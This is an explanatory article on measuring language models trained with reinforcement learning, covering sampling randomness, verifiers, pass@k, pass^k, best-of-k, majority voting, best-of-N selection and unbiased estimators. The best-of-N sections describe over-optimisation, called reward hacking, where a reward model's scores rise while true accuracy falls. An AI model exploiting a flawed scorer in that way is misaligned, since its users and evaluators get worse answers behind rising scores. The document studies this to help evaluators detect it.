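# Pass@k, best-of-k and mean reward: measuring a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and the uncertainty of the scores

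## Sampled outputs, rewards and random seeds

A large language model is a program that writes by continuing whatever text it receives. Developers first train it on a large amount of existing text. Many then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which a computer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This is now one of the main ways to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other work whose results a computer can check. To measure the improvement, an evaluator compares the model's scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, before and after reinforcement learning.

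A language model usually gives a different output each time it runs on the same problem, so its score depends on how many outputs the evaluator samples and how the evaluator combines their results into one number. Two scores can also differ by chance alone.

### From prompt to sample

The evaluator gives the model a prompt, such as a mathematics problem with an instruction to end with the answer. The model produces its output one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A typical model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software around the model then picks one token and adds it to the text. The step repeats with the longer text.

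The temperature, T, controls how evenly probability is spread over the vocabulary. A token with raw score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through the example of a customer-service model with four possible next tokens, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

At a temperature of 1, the top-scoring token, which starts an order lookup, comes up about 64% of the time, and the lowest-scoring one, which denies the customer's request, about 2% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the top token to 87% and reduces the bottom one to about 0.1%. At a temperature of 2, the top token comes up less than half the time, and the bottom one 8% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. At ordinary temperatures, the software uses a pseudo-random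 number to choose the token, so a token with probability 0.2 appears in about a fifth of draws.

A sample is one complete output. Papers also call it a "rollout" or "generation", or a "trajectory" when the model is an agent that takes a series of actions. For any prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every possible output y, and researchers call this distribution the policy and write it π(y | x). The sampling settings are part of the policy, so the same model at two temperatures is strictly two policies, which can earn different scores. Training and testing often use different settings. For example, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran their own training at temperature 1.0 and their evaluations at 0.6 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

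Two runs of one model differ mainly because the random draws differ. A random seed is the number that starts the pseudo-random generator, and the same seed gives the same sequence of draws. A new seed will probably change some early token, and because every later token depends on the text so far, the rest of the output can be completely different. Hydari and Iqbal point out that in an agent, one changed token can mean a different database query, and the agent then continues from a different result.

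Fixing the seed or setting the temperature to zero does not remove all of the variation. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines ran one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 shared their first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The variation came from the server, which processes requests in batches. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore the rounding errors. When the researchers used routines that add in a fixed order, all 1,000 outputs matched. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) raises the possibility that the same small numerical shifts also affect performance above temperature zero, where they would be hard to distinguish from ordinary sampling.

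### Rewards and the programs that assign them

A reward is a number that measures how good a sample is, and a verifier is the program that computes it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes several kinds of verifier. Answer checkers extract the final answer from a sample and compare it with a reference answer. Other verifiers execute the sample, for instance by running a program against unit tests (small automatic tests of whether code behaves as it should). Others are language models that judge the sample against a reference.

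Most verifiers for mathematics and code give a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A continuous reward fits better when a task has degrees of success. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, train models to locate objects in images and to make programs run faster. In both tasks, one sample can be slightly or much better than another without either being simply right.

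The accuracy of a reward depends on its verifier. A checker that compares strings will reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2", even though the two are equal. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and accept incorrect programs. So when an evaluator reports that a model "solved" a problem, it means that a sample passed the verifier.

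### What the training does

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", usually shortened to RLVR. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models commonly took its rewards from a second model trained to predict human preferences. RLVR replaces that model with a verifier. DeepSeek-R1 then made the approach popular. For each training problem, the system draws a group of samples from the current policy and the verifier scores them. The system then updates the model's weights to make the better samples in the group more likely and the worse ones less likely, and repeats the cycle with samples from the updated policy.

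The best-known method of this type is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward and divides by the spread of rewards in the group. The result determines how strongly the update pushes that sample's probability up or down. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a typical recent set-up, with eight samples per prompt at temperature 1.0 and a reward of 1 for each answer that the checker Math-Verify accepts. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every sample's reward equals the group average, so the problem contributes nothing to the update.

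The usual objective is the mean reward, J = E[r], where r is the reward of a single sample and E is the average (expected value) over the problems the system might pick and the samples the policy might produce. With pass/fail rewards, J is the probability that one sample passes on a randomly chosen problem.

Mean reward does not show how much a policy's rewards vary between samples. Suppose one policy earns a reward of exactly 0.5 every time, and another earns 0.45 nine times in ten and 0.95 the tenth time. Both have a mean reward of 0.5, so someone who draws a single sample can expect the same reward from either. Someone who draws twenty independent samples and keeps the best has about an 88% chance of getting 0.95 from the second policy, but will always get 0.5 from the first. Ramasubramanian and colleagues build their training method around this difference. It is also why evaluators report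 pass@k (the chance that at least one of k samples passes) and best-of-k (the expected highest reward among k samples) alongside the mean.

### One problem's success probability, and a benchmark full of them

For pass/fail rewards, the success probability p, the chance that one sample passes, fully describes a policy's performance on one problem. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that p is a fixed number once the problem, the model, its settings and the verifier are fixed, even though the outcomes of repeated attempts vary. The evaluator can't observe p directly, so they estimate it as c/n, where c is the number of successes in n samples. Because p depends on both the model and the problem, the same problem can have p = 0.9 for one model and 0.1 for another.

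A benchmark with M problems therefore has M success probabilities, and the model's mean reward on the benchmark is their average. Very different sets of probabilities can share an average. Take a benchmark of 100 problems and two models:

- The coin-flip model has p = 0.5 on every problem.
- The all-or-nothing model has p = 1 on 50 problems and p = 0 on the other 50.

A model that has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems on every attempt has the same mean reward, 0.5, as a model that always solves 50 of them and never solves the rest. With two independent attempts per problem, the first model will solve about 75 problems at least once, while the second will still solve 50. Retrying after a failure is therefore useful only with the first model, but the second is completely reliable on half of the problems.

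Real models fall at different points between these extremes. In one of the two settings reported in *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for AI agents, Gemini fully passed 19 of the 25 tasks on some but not all of its eight attempts, and never passed the other six. Opus passed six tasks on every attempt, 11 on some, and eight on none. Opus was more dependable but also had more tasks it never passed, which is hard to see from an average.

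Reinforcement learning can change the spread of success rates across problems as well as their mean. Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on a set of questions called Minerva before and after reinforcement learning. After training, more problems had a success rate near 1 and fewer had low rates such as 0.1 or 0.2, but more also had a rate of exactly 0.

The observed rate c/n varies more from problem to problem than p does. If the coin-flip model makes eight attempts at each of its 100 problems, about 29 problems will show either two or fewer successes or six or more. These will look like hard and easy problems, though all 100 are equally difficult for the model. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) estimates the underlying distribution of p statistically, because using the raw rates directly would count sampling noise as real differences. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*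 (2025) takes a simpler approach and assumes that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters. These curves can peak in the middle, like the coin-flip model, or at both ends, like the all-or-nothing one.

### Where luck enters a score

Chance affects a benchmark score at three stages. One is evaluation, where the random seed determines which samples are drawn from the trained model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) documents that changing this seed can move the score on a small benchmark by several points.

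The training seed fixes the random parts of the training run, such as the order of the training problems and the samples that the model learns from. A different training seed gives a different model, with its own value of p on every problem, so testing one trained model, however carefully, can't show how much the result depends on the seed. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error from the choice of test items.

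The choice of test items is the remaining source of uncertainty. The benchmark's builders could have picked other problems of the same kind, and the model would have scored a little differently on them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. Even if both models always give the same answers, the lead of two means little, because each count would typically shift by about five with a fresh set of 100 questions. Rerunning the evaluation with new seeds cannot measure this uncertainty, because every run uses the same problems. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) makes this point about its own repeated runs.

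Whether a score's uncertainty should include the choice of problems depends on the claim. Milletarì and Kundu distinguish a model's performance on one fixed benchmark from its performance on the wider population of tasks that the benchmark represents. An evaluator can estimate performance on the benchmark as precisely as desired by drawing more samples, but uncertainty about the wider population remains even when the evaluator knows every p on the benchmark exactly.

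Two statistics describe the size of these effects, and papers sometimes report one where readers expect the other. The standard deviation measures how far single results typically fall from their average, while the standard error measures how uncertain the average itself is. Suppose an evaluator tests one trained model with five evaluation seeds and gets scores of 48, 52, 50, 48 and 52. The differences from the average of 50 are −2, 2, 0, −2 and 2, and their squares add up to 16. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of runs, gives a variance of 4, and its square root, 2, is the standard deviation. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which here is 2/√5, or about 0.9. With more runs, the standard deviation would settle near some fixed value, while the standard error would keep shrinking, with four times as many runs needed to halve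 it.

The standard deviation of a single pass/fail result depends only on the probability of passing, p, and equals √(p(1 − p)). Wang applies the same formula to HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. If the problems are treated as a random sample from a larger population, a model that solves half of them has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/164), or about 4 percentage points.

With one sample on each of 100 randomly selected problems, the same calculation gives both the coin-flip model and the all-or-nothing model a standard error of 5 points. The coin-flip model's uncertainty comes entirely from the evaluation seed, so drawing ten samples per problem reduces its standard error to about 1.6 points. The all-or-nothing model's uncertainty comes entirely from which problems were selected, so drawing more samples per problem doesn't reduce its standard error.

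## Choosing between mean reward, pass@k and best-of-k

An evaluator who has drawn several samples on each problem can summarise them by mean reward, pass@k or best-of-k. Each measure corresponds to a different way of using the model, so the right choice depends on how many attempts the model gets and whether someone can recognise the best one.

### One attempt or several

With pass/fail rewards, the mean reward on a problem, E[r], is the success probability p, and papers often call it pass@1. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes pass@1 as what a user would experience from a single query.

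Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent samples passes. Each sample fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success probability p | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

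When p, the chance that one attempt solves a problem, is small, ten attempts are almost ten times as likely to produce a solution as one. When p is large, pass@10 is already close to 100% and has little room to rise. Pass@k at a large k therefore mostly measures how a model does on problems it rarely solves. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 on a problem adds 40 points to pass@1 but only about a tenth of a point to pass@10. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 adds less than a point to pass@1 but 54 points to pass@100.

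If users will make a set number of attempts, k should be that number. Otherwise, the choice depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Yue and colleagues wanted to know which problems a model can solve at all, so they used values of k in the hundreds and higher. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO* stops at k = 32, on the grounds that a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct answer by luck and makes models harder to tell apart. For example, pure guessing on multiple-choice questions with four options has p = 0.25 and a pass@16 of 99%.

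### Rewards with degrees of success

Pass@k needs a line between passing and failing. When a reward can take many values, as with the speed of a program, evaluators use best-of-k, the expected highest reward among k independent samples:

best-of-k = E[max(r₁, …, r_k)].

For rewards between 0 and 1, there is another way to write this. Pick a threshold t and count a sample as a success if its reward is above t. The probability that at least one of k samples succeeds is then 1 − (1 − P(r > t))^k, which is simply pass@k for that threshold. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives best-of-k:

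best-of-k = ∫₀¹ [1 − (1 − P(r > t))^k] dt.

This works because a highest reward of 0.7, say, is above exactly 70% of the thresholds.

At k = 1, the expression in brackets in the formula is P(r > t), and its integral is the mean reward. Pass@1 is also the mean reward, so all three measures are equal. With pass/fail rewards, P(r > t) equals p at every threshold below 1, so the integral is 1 − (1 − p)^k and best-of-k equals pass@k. Ramasubramanian and colleagues note that neither pass@k nor best-of-k can fall as k grows, and that both approach the highest reward the policy can produce. A pass@64 from one paper will therefore tend to be higher than a pass@8 from another, even if the models are identical.

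Suppose policy A always scores 0.5, while policy B scores 1 with probability 0.1 and about 0.444 otherwise. Both have a mean reward of 0.5, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.444 ≈ 0.5. The best of ten samples from A is still 0.5. Ten samples from B include at least one perfect score with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65, and the best is 0.444 the rest of the time. B's best-of-10 is 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.444, or about 0.81. A policy that scored 0.8 every time would have a much higher mean reward than B but a slightly lower best-of-10.

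An evaluator could also turn these rewards into passes and failures, but the result would depend heavily on the threshold. A never passes if a pass requires a reward above 0.9 and always passes if it requires only 0.48, while B has a pass@10 of 65% in both cases. Best-of-k avoids the need to choose a threshold by averaging over all of them, but it assumes that a gain from 0.4 to 0.5 is worth as much as a gain from 0.9 to 1.

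### Computing the measure before averaging

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of its problems' pass@k values. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) writes it as the expected value of 1 − (1 − p(x))^k over the problems x, where p(x) is the success probability on problem x. Putting the benchmark's mean success probability into the formula instead usually gives a wrong answer when k is above 1.

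Milletarì and Kundu give an example in which an agent has p = 0.2 on three quarters of its tasks and p = 0.8 on the rest, for a mean of 0.35. Putting 0.35 into the formula gives a pass@5 of 88%. The true figure is 75%, the weighted average of 67% for the tasks with p = 0.2 and almost 100% for those with p = 0.8.

The error is always an overestimate, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so extra success probability on an easy problem can't make up for a lack of it on a hard one. The all-or-nothing model, with p = 1 on half of its problems and p = 0 on the rest, is the extreme case. Putting its mean of 0.5 into the formula gives a pass@10 of 99.9%, but its actual pass@10 is 50%.

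For best-of-k, the evaluator likewise finds the expected maximum on each problem first, then averages over problems. Estimating the value for a single problem from a limited number of samples also takes some care and has its own formulas.

### When every attempt has to succeed

For some uses, one success in k attempts is not enough. An agent that handles refunds has to get them right each time, and a company can't undo nine wrong refunds by pointing to a correct tenth. Pass^k (usually read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k independent samples pass:

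pass^k = p^k.

The benchmark τ-bench introduced pass^k for agents. An agent with p = 0.9 on a task has a pass@8 of almost 100% and a pass^8 of 43%. Milletarì and Kundu write that pass@k measures whether an agent can complete a task if it is allowed to retry, and pass^k whether it succeeds consistently. They add that retrying can be a poor solution on long tasks, because each attempt takes a lot of time and computation.

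Pass^k also needs a separate calculation for each problem, and here the shortcut underestimates it. In the example with a mean of 0.35, the shortcut gives a pass^5 of 0.5%, but the correct average is 8%. Nearly all of that 8% comes from the quarter of tasks on which the agent is strong.

Pass@k and pass^k can rank two models in opposite orders. The coin-flip model, with p = 0.5 on every problem, scores higher than the all-or-nothing model on pass@2 (75% versus 50%) but lower on pass^2 (25% versus 50%).

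### Who can recognise a good output

Pass@k and best-of-k describe what a user can get from k runs only if the user can tell which of the k samples is best. This is possible for some tasks. A programmer with a thorough set of unit tests can run ten candidate programs and keep one that passes. Someone who wants a formal proof can use a proof checker, and someone who wants faster code can time each version.

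A user with an ordinary mathematics question can't use the benchmark's verifier, because it compares the model's answer with a reference answer that the user doesn't have. For an essay or advice, there may be no program that measures quality reliably, even on a benchmark. Users in both cases need another way to choose among the samples.

Pass@k is an upper limit on the success rate of any method of picking one of k outputs, because no method can pick a correct output from a set that contains none. Picking at random gives an expected success rate equal to the mean reward. Yue and colleagues preferred pass@k to practical selection methods because these might miss a correct sample.

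Majority voting is a practical method that takes the most common final answer among the k samples. It needs no verifier, but a program must be able to compare the answers. Its score is the probability that the most common answer is correct, which depends on both p and how the wrong answers are distributed.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time. If no single wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time, the correct answer will win almost every large vote. But if the other 60% of samples all make the same mistake, voting lowers accuracy. With 11 samples, the correct answer wins only 25% of the time, although at least one sample is correct 99.6% of the time. As the number of samples grows, the first figure approaches zero and the second approaches 100%.

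### Picking the output with a scorer

Another practical method, usually called best-of-N, is to have a program score the samples and return the highest-scoring one. The scorer is often a reward model, a second model trained to predict which outputs people prefer or which answers are correct. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes the trade-off, in which a larger N raises the expected score, with diminishing returns, but takes more compute.

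Best-of-N with a scorer is easily confused with the best-of-k measure, but it selects the sample with the highest score S, whereas best-of-k selects the one with the highest true reward R. With best-of-N, the evaluator then has to check the R of the selected sample. The value of the procedure is the expected R of that sample, which, unlike best-of-k, can fall as N grows.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, measured how best-of-N accuracy changes with N on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They stored 512 answers from each of three small models to each of 1,319 test problems, then used a reward model, OASST-RM-2.1, to pick the best of N answers for values of N up to 256. As N grew, the reward model's score for the chosen answer kept rising, but the answer's accuracy peaked and then fell.

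The size of the damage depended on the model:

- Gemma-2-2B was 4.2 points more accurate at N = 256 than with a single sample, but it would have gained at least 4.8 points with a smaller N.
- Llama-3.2-3B could have gained at least 0.3 points with a smaller N, but at N = 256 it was 0.5 points below its single-sample accuracy.
- Qwen3.5-4B did best at N = 1. At N = 256 it had lost 1.5 points.

Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking, and the scorer caused it here. When Schweisthal and colleagues repeated the experiment with a better reward model from the Skywork family, all three models were more accurate at N = 256 than at N = 1, and Gemma gained almost 24 points.

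An evaluator who looks only at the scores would see steady improvement in all these cases, so finding the best N requires true rewards for at least some outputs. Schweisthal and colleagues estimated the accuracy at every N using one checked answer on each of 3,973 other problems, but the estimates were still noisy. For Qwen with the weaker scorer, choosing the N with the highest accuracy according to their main estimator did harm in 73% of repetitions. A more cautious rule, which keeps N = 1 unless the data clearly support a gain, did harm in 14%.

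### Why more samples can hurt

When N is large, best-of-N depends on how accurate the scorer is on unusual outputs. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Whether or Where?* that at N = 64, about half of the chosen outputs come from the top 1% of scores. A reward model can rank ordinary outputs well and still be wrong about these high-scoring ones, as *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out.

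*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one sample to two raises accuracy if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. With many samples, the result depends less on average scores and more on which group has more extreme high scores. As the number of samples grows, accuracy can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

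Suppose that both groups' scores follow normal distributions. If correct answers have the higher average but wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls towards zero. Yano and colleagues estimate roughly where the wrong answers catch up:

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

Here μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and 0 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one 71% of the time. This makes the scorer look useful, but n* is only about 7. If σ_w is 1.25, n* is about 3,000. A modest difference in the scorer's errors can therefore determine whether over-optimisation appears at any N a user would try.

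Even a scorer that never causes performance to fall can be much less useful than a verifier. With a verifier, the probability of failure, (1 − p)^N, shrinks exponentially with N. Yano and colleagues show that with an imperfect scorer it may shrink only as a power law in N.

Gui and colleagues measured how often over-optimisation happens by testing 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 stored responses to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the outputs in the top eighth of scores were worse than the average output. All six were on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 points at N = 32. Three other reward models reduced accuracy as soon as N went above 1, and two of them reduced it by more than 16 points.

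The same researchers also tried four reward models on GSM8K, with answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found no statistically clear fall up to N = 256. This doesn't contradict the results of Schweisthal and colleagues, who used different models and found a fall with only one of their two scorers. The experiments suggest that over-optimisation is uncommon with recent reward models but can be severe, and that a result for one pairing of scorer and model may not hold for another. A fall is also still possible at larger values of N than the researchers tested.

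A best-of-N result depends on the scorer as well as the policy. If accuracy at N = 64 goes up after reinforcement learning, the policy may have improved, or its outputs may just have become easier for that scorer to rank. Reporting pass@k for the same samples helps to separate these explanations, since it shows whether the samples included correct outputs.

### Names that mislead

Papers use several names for these quantities, and similar names can refer to very different ones.

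| Name in a paper | What it usually refers to |
|---|---|
| avg@k, mean@k, "pass@1 over 64 samples" | Mean reward, estimated from several samples per problem |
| best@k | The highest reward among k samples; equal to pass@k for pass/fail rewards |
| maj@k, cons@k | Accuracy of a majority vote among k samples |
| best-of-N | Often the true reward of the output that a scorer picks |
| Greedy accuracy | The result of always taking the most probable token |

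*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports both mean@32 and best@32. Mean@32 is the average accuracy over 32 samples per problem, and best@32 is the share of problems with at least one correct sample among the 32. If the model solves a problem in eight of its 32 samples, that problem scores 25% on mean@32 and 100% on best@32.

The number after the @ sign also has two meanings. In mean@32, it is the number of samples used for the estimate. Mean@64 estimates the same quantity more precisely, so the two can reasonably be compared. In pass@32, the number is part of the measure's definition, so pass@64 is a different and usually higher quantity. In "pass@1 over 64 samples", the 1 defines the measure and the 64 is the sample size.

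Papers sometimes use "pass@1" for greedy accuracy as well as for the average over sampled outputs. Greedy decoding produces essentially one output per problem, so its accuracy can be higher or lower than that average. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) uses greedy decoding for its main results and random sampling for its separate pass@k results, and warns that the two sets are not directly comparable. Comparing greedy accuracy from the first set with pass@5 from the second would mix the benefit of extra attempts with the effect of a different decoding method.

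## Estimating pass@k and best-of-k from a finite set of samples

The formulas for pass@k and best-of-k contain the true success probability p or the true distribution of rewards. An evaluator knows neither and has to estimate both metrics from n samples on each problem.

The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to draw exactly k samples per problem and report the share of problems with at least one success. This estimate is right on average but varies a lot from run to run. To reduce this variation, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew 200 samples on each HumanEval problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

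### Averaging over every group of k

Suppose c of the n samples pass. Each possible group of k samples from the n shows what a user with k attempts might have got. The estimate of pass@k is the share of these groups that contain at least one passing sample.

Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to pick k things from n. A group without a success consists entirely of failed samples. There are n − c failed samples, so C(n − c, k) groups have no success, and

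estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

With 16 samples, two of which pass, there are C(16, 8) = 12,870 groups of eight. Of these, C(14, 8) = 3,003 contain neither passing sample, so the estimate of pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or 0.767. If fewer than k samples fail, every group of k contains a passing sample and the estimate is 1.

This estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the evaluation equals the true pass@k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives a short proof. The estimate is the fraction of groups that contain at least one success. Any one group consists of k independent samples, so it contains a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the true pass@k. The expected value of the fraction is therefore also the true pass@k. The groups overlap and so are not independent of one another, but this doesn't affect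 the expected value of an average.

Chen and colleagues prove the same result with algebra. The probability of exactly i successes in n samples is C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i). Writing out the factorials shows that C(n − i, k) C(n, i) / C(n, k) = C(n − k, i). The expected share of groups without a success is therefore

Σ C(n − k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = (1 − p)^k Σ C(n − k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − k − i) = (1 − p)^k,

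where i runs from 0 to n − k. The second sum equals 1 because it adds up the probabilities of every possible number of successes in n − k samples.

Both proofs assume that the evaluator chose n in advance. An evaluator who stops sampling a problem as soon as a sample passes will get a score that is too high on average. Suppose that p = 0.5 and the evaluator stops at the first success or after two samples, whichever comes first. Half of the time the first sample passes and the observed success rate is 1. A quarter of the time only the second passes and the rate is 0.5. Otherwise the rate is 0. The average is 0.625, although the true pass@1 is 0.5.

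### Why the obvious formula is too low

The "plug-in" estimate of pass@k replaces p with c/n in the formula, giving 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, and is biased low. With two successes in 16 samples, it puts pass@8 at 1 − (14/16)^8, or 0.656, which is 11 percentage points below the unbiased estimate.

The plug-in formula gives the chance of finding at least one success when the evaluator draws k samples from the n with replacement, so the same failed sample can come up several times. Without replacement, each failure drawn leaves fewer failures among the remaining samples, so the next draw is more likely to be a success.

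To see which method is right, suppose p = 0.5 and the evaluator draws two samples to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75.

| Successes in two samples | Probability | Plug-in estimate | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.75 |

This again happens because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises. When c/n is too high, the estimate rises less than it falls when c/n is too low by the same amount. The evaluator applies the formula to these noisy success rates and then averages the results, which makes pass@k too low on average, whereas averaging p over problems before applying the formula makes it too high.

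The error shrinks as n grows. For a problem with p = 0.1, the true pass@10 is 65%, but the plug-in estimate averages 49% with 10 samples and 62% with 50. A lab that draws more samples will therefore report a higher score for the same model. Chen and colleagues found that the estimate is still too low even when n is more than five times k. Averaging over more problems doesn't remove the bias, because it has the same sign on every problem where p is between 0 and 1.

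Pass^k has a similar estimator, C(c, k) / C(n, k), which is the share of groups of k samples in which every sample passes. The plug-in formula, (c/n)^k, is too high here, as Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) note in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*. With 14 successes in 16 samples, the unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 0.233 and the plug-in estimate is 0.344.

### Computing it without enormous numbers

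The numbers of groups quickly become too large for a computer to handle in the ordinary way. C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10^58. C(10,000, 1,000) has about 1,400 digits, while standard floating-point numbers stop at around 10^308. Chen and colleagues avoid this by cancelling factors and evaluating the ratio as a product:

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × (1 − k/(n − c + 2)) × … × (1 − k/n).

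The product has one factor for each success. With n = 16, c = 2 and k = 8, it is (1 − 8/15) × (1 − 8/16), or 0.233, and subtracting it from 1 gives 0.767 again. The program should return 1 directly when n − c is less than k, and 0 when c is 0.

An evaluator can compute the whole curve with a relation that Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) derive in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. Going from k to k + 1 multiplies the share of groups without a success by (n − c − k)/(n − k). The share is 1 at k = 0, so one pass through the values of k gives every estimate up to k = n.

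On any one problem, all of these estimates are computed from the same count c. If chance makes one point on the curve too high, it will usually make the neighbouring points too high as well, so a smooth curve with 100 points does not provide 100 independent pieces of evidence.

The curve also describes a model at only one temperature, and the best temperature depends on k. Chen and colleagues found that a model with 679 million parameters had its highest pass@1 at temperature 0.2 and its highest pass@100 at 0.8. Higher temperatures make the samples more varied, which helps when only one of them has to pass. A curve from a single set of samples will therefore understate what the model could do at some values of k with a better temperature.

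### Best-of-k from sorted rewards

The same approach works for rewards that measure degrees of success. The evaluator takes every group of k samples, finds the highest reward in each group, and averages these maximums. Each group consists of k independent samples, so its expected maximum is the true best-of-k, and the average is therefore unbiased.

Walder and Karkhanis show how to do this without listing the groups. Sort the rewards from lowest to highest and call them r(1), r(2), …, r(n). Reward r(i) is the highest in a group if the group contains it and takes its other k − 1 members from the i − 1 samples below it. There are C(i − 1, k − 1) groups like that, so

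estimated best-of-k = Σ [C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)] × r(i), with i running from k to n.

The sum starts at i = k because the lowest k − 1 rewards can never be the highest in a group of k. Samples with equal rewards can go in any order.

Suppose four samples have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and k = 2. Of the six possible pairs, 0.4 is the higher reward in one, 0.6 in two and 0.9 in three. The estimate of best-of-2 is therefore (1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.9)/6, or 0.717, while the mean reward is 0.525. Drawing the pairs with replacement would give 0.669, which is too low for the same reason as the plug-in estimate of pass@k.

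The weights can be computed safely by starting with the highest reward, whose weight is k/n, and working down. The weight of r(i − 1) is the weight of r(i) multiplied by (i − k)/(i − 1). In the example, the weights are 1/2, 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and 0. If all the rewards are 0 or 1, the weights of the c successes add up to the estimate of pass@k.

The top reward has a weight of k/n, so with 64 samples and k = 32, half of the total weight is on one sample. If the verifier mistakenly gives that sample a high reward, the estimate for that problem can be badly wrong, even though the mean reward barely changes.

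### When n equals k

If the evaluator draws exactly k samples, there is only one group of k, so the estimate of pass@k for a problem is 1 if any sample passed and 0 if none did. When k is 16, a problem with one success and a problem with 15 successes both get an estimate of 1. For best-of-k, the estimate is the highest reward in the set.

Averaging the zeros and ones over a benchmark gives its coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. This is an unbiased estimate of pass@k, and with many problems it may be precise enough, but it discards most of the information in the counts. For example, a problem with p = 0.05 has a true pass@16 of 0.56. With 16 samples, the estimate will be 0 in 44% of evaluations and 1 in the rest. With 64 samples, there will typically be around three successes. Two, three and four successes give estimates of 0.44, 0.58 and 0.69, all much closer to the true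 value than 0 or 1.

*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of text-generating diffusion models, calculates the worst-case sampling error of the estimator and recommends drawing two to four times as many samples as the largest k.

### Why no formula works when k is above n

Researchers often want pass@k for a k that is too large to sample in practice. Kazdan and colleagues give the example of a company whose model has hundreds of millions of users. Behaviour that is too rare to appear in a test of 100 samples per prompt will still occur many times after release.

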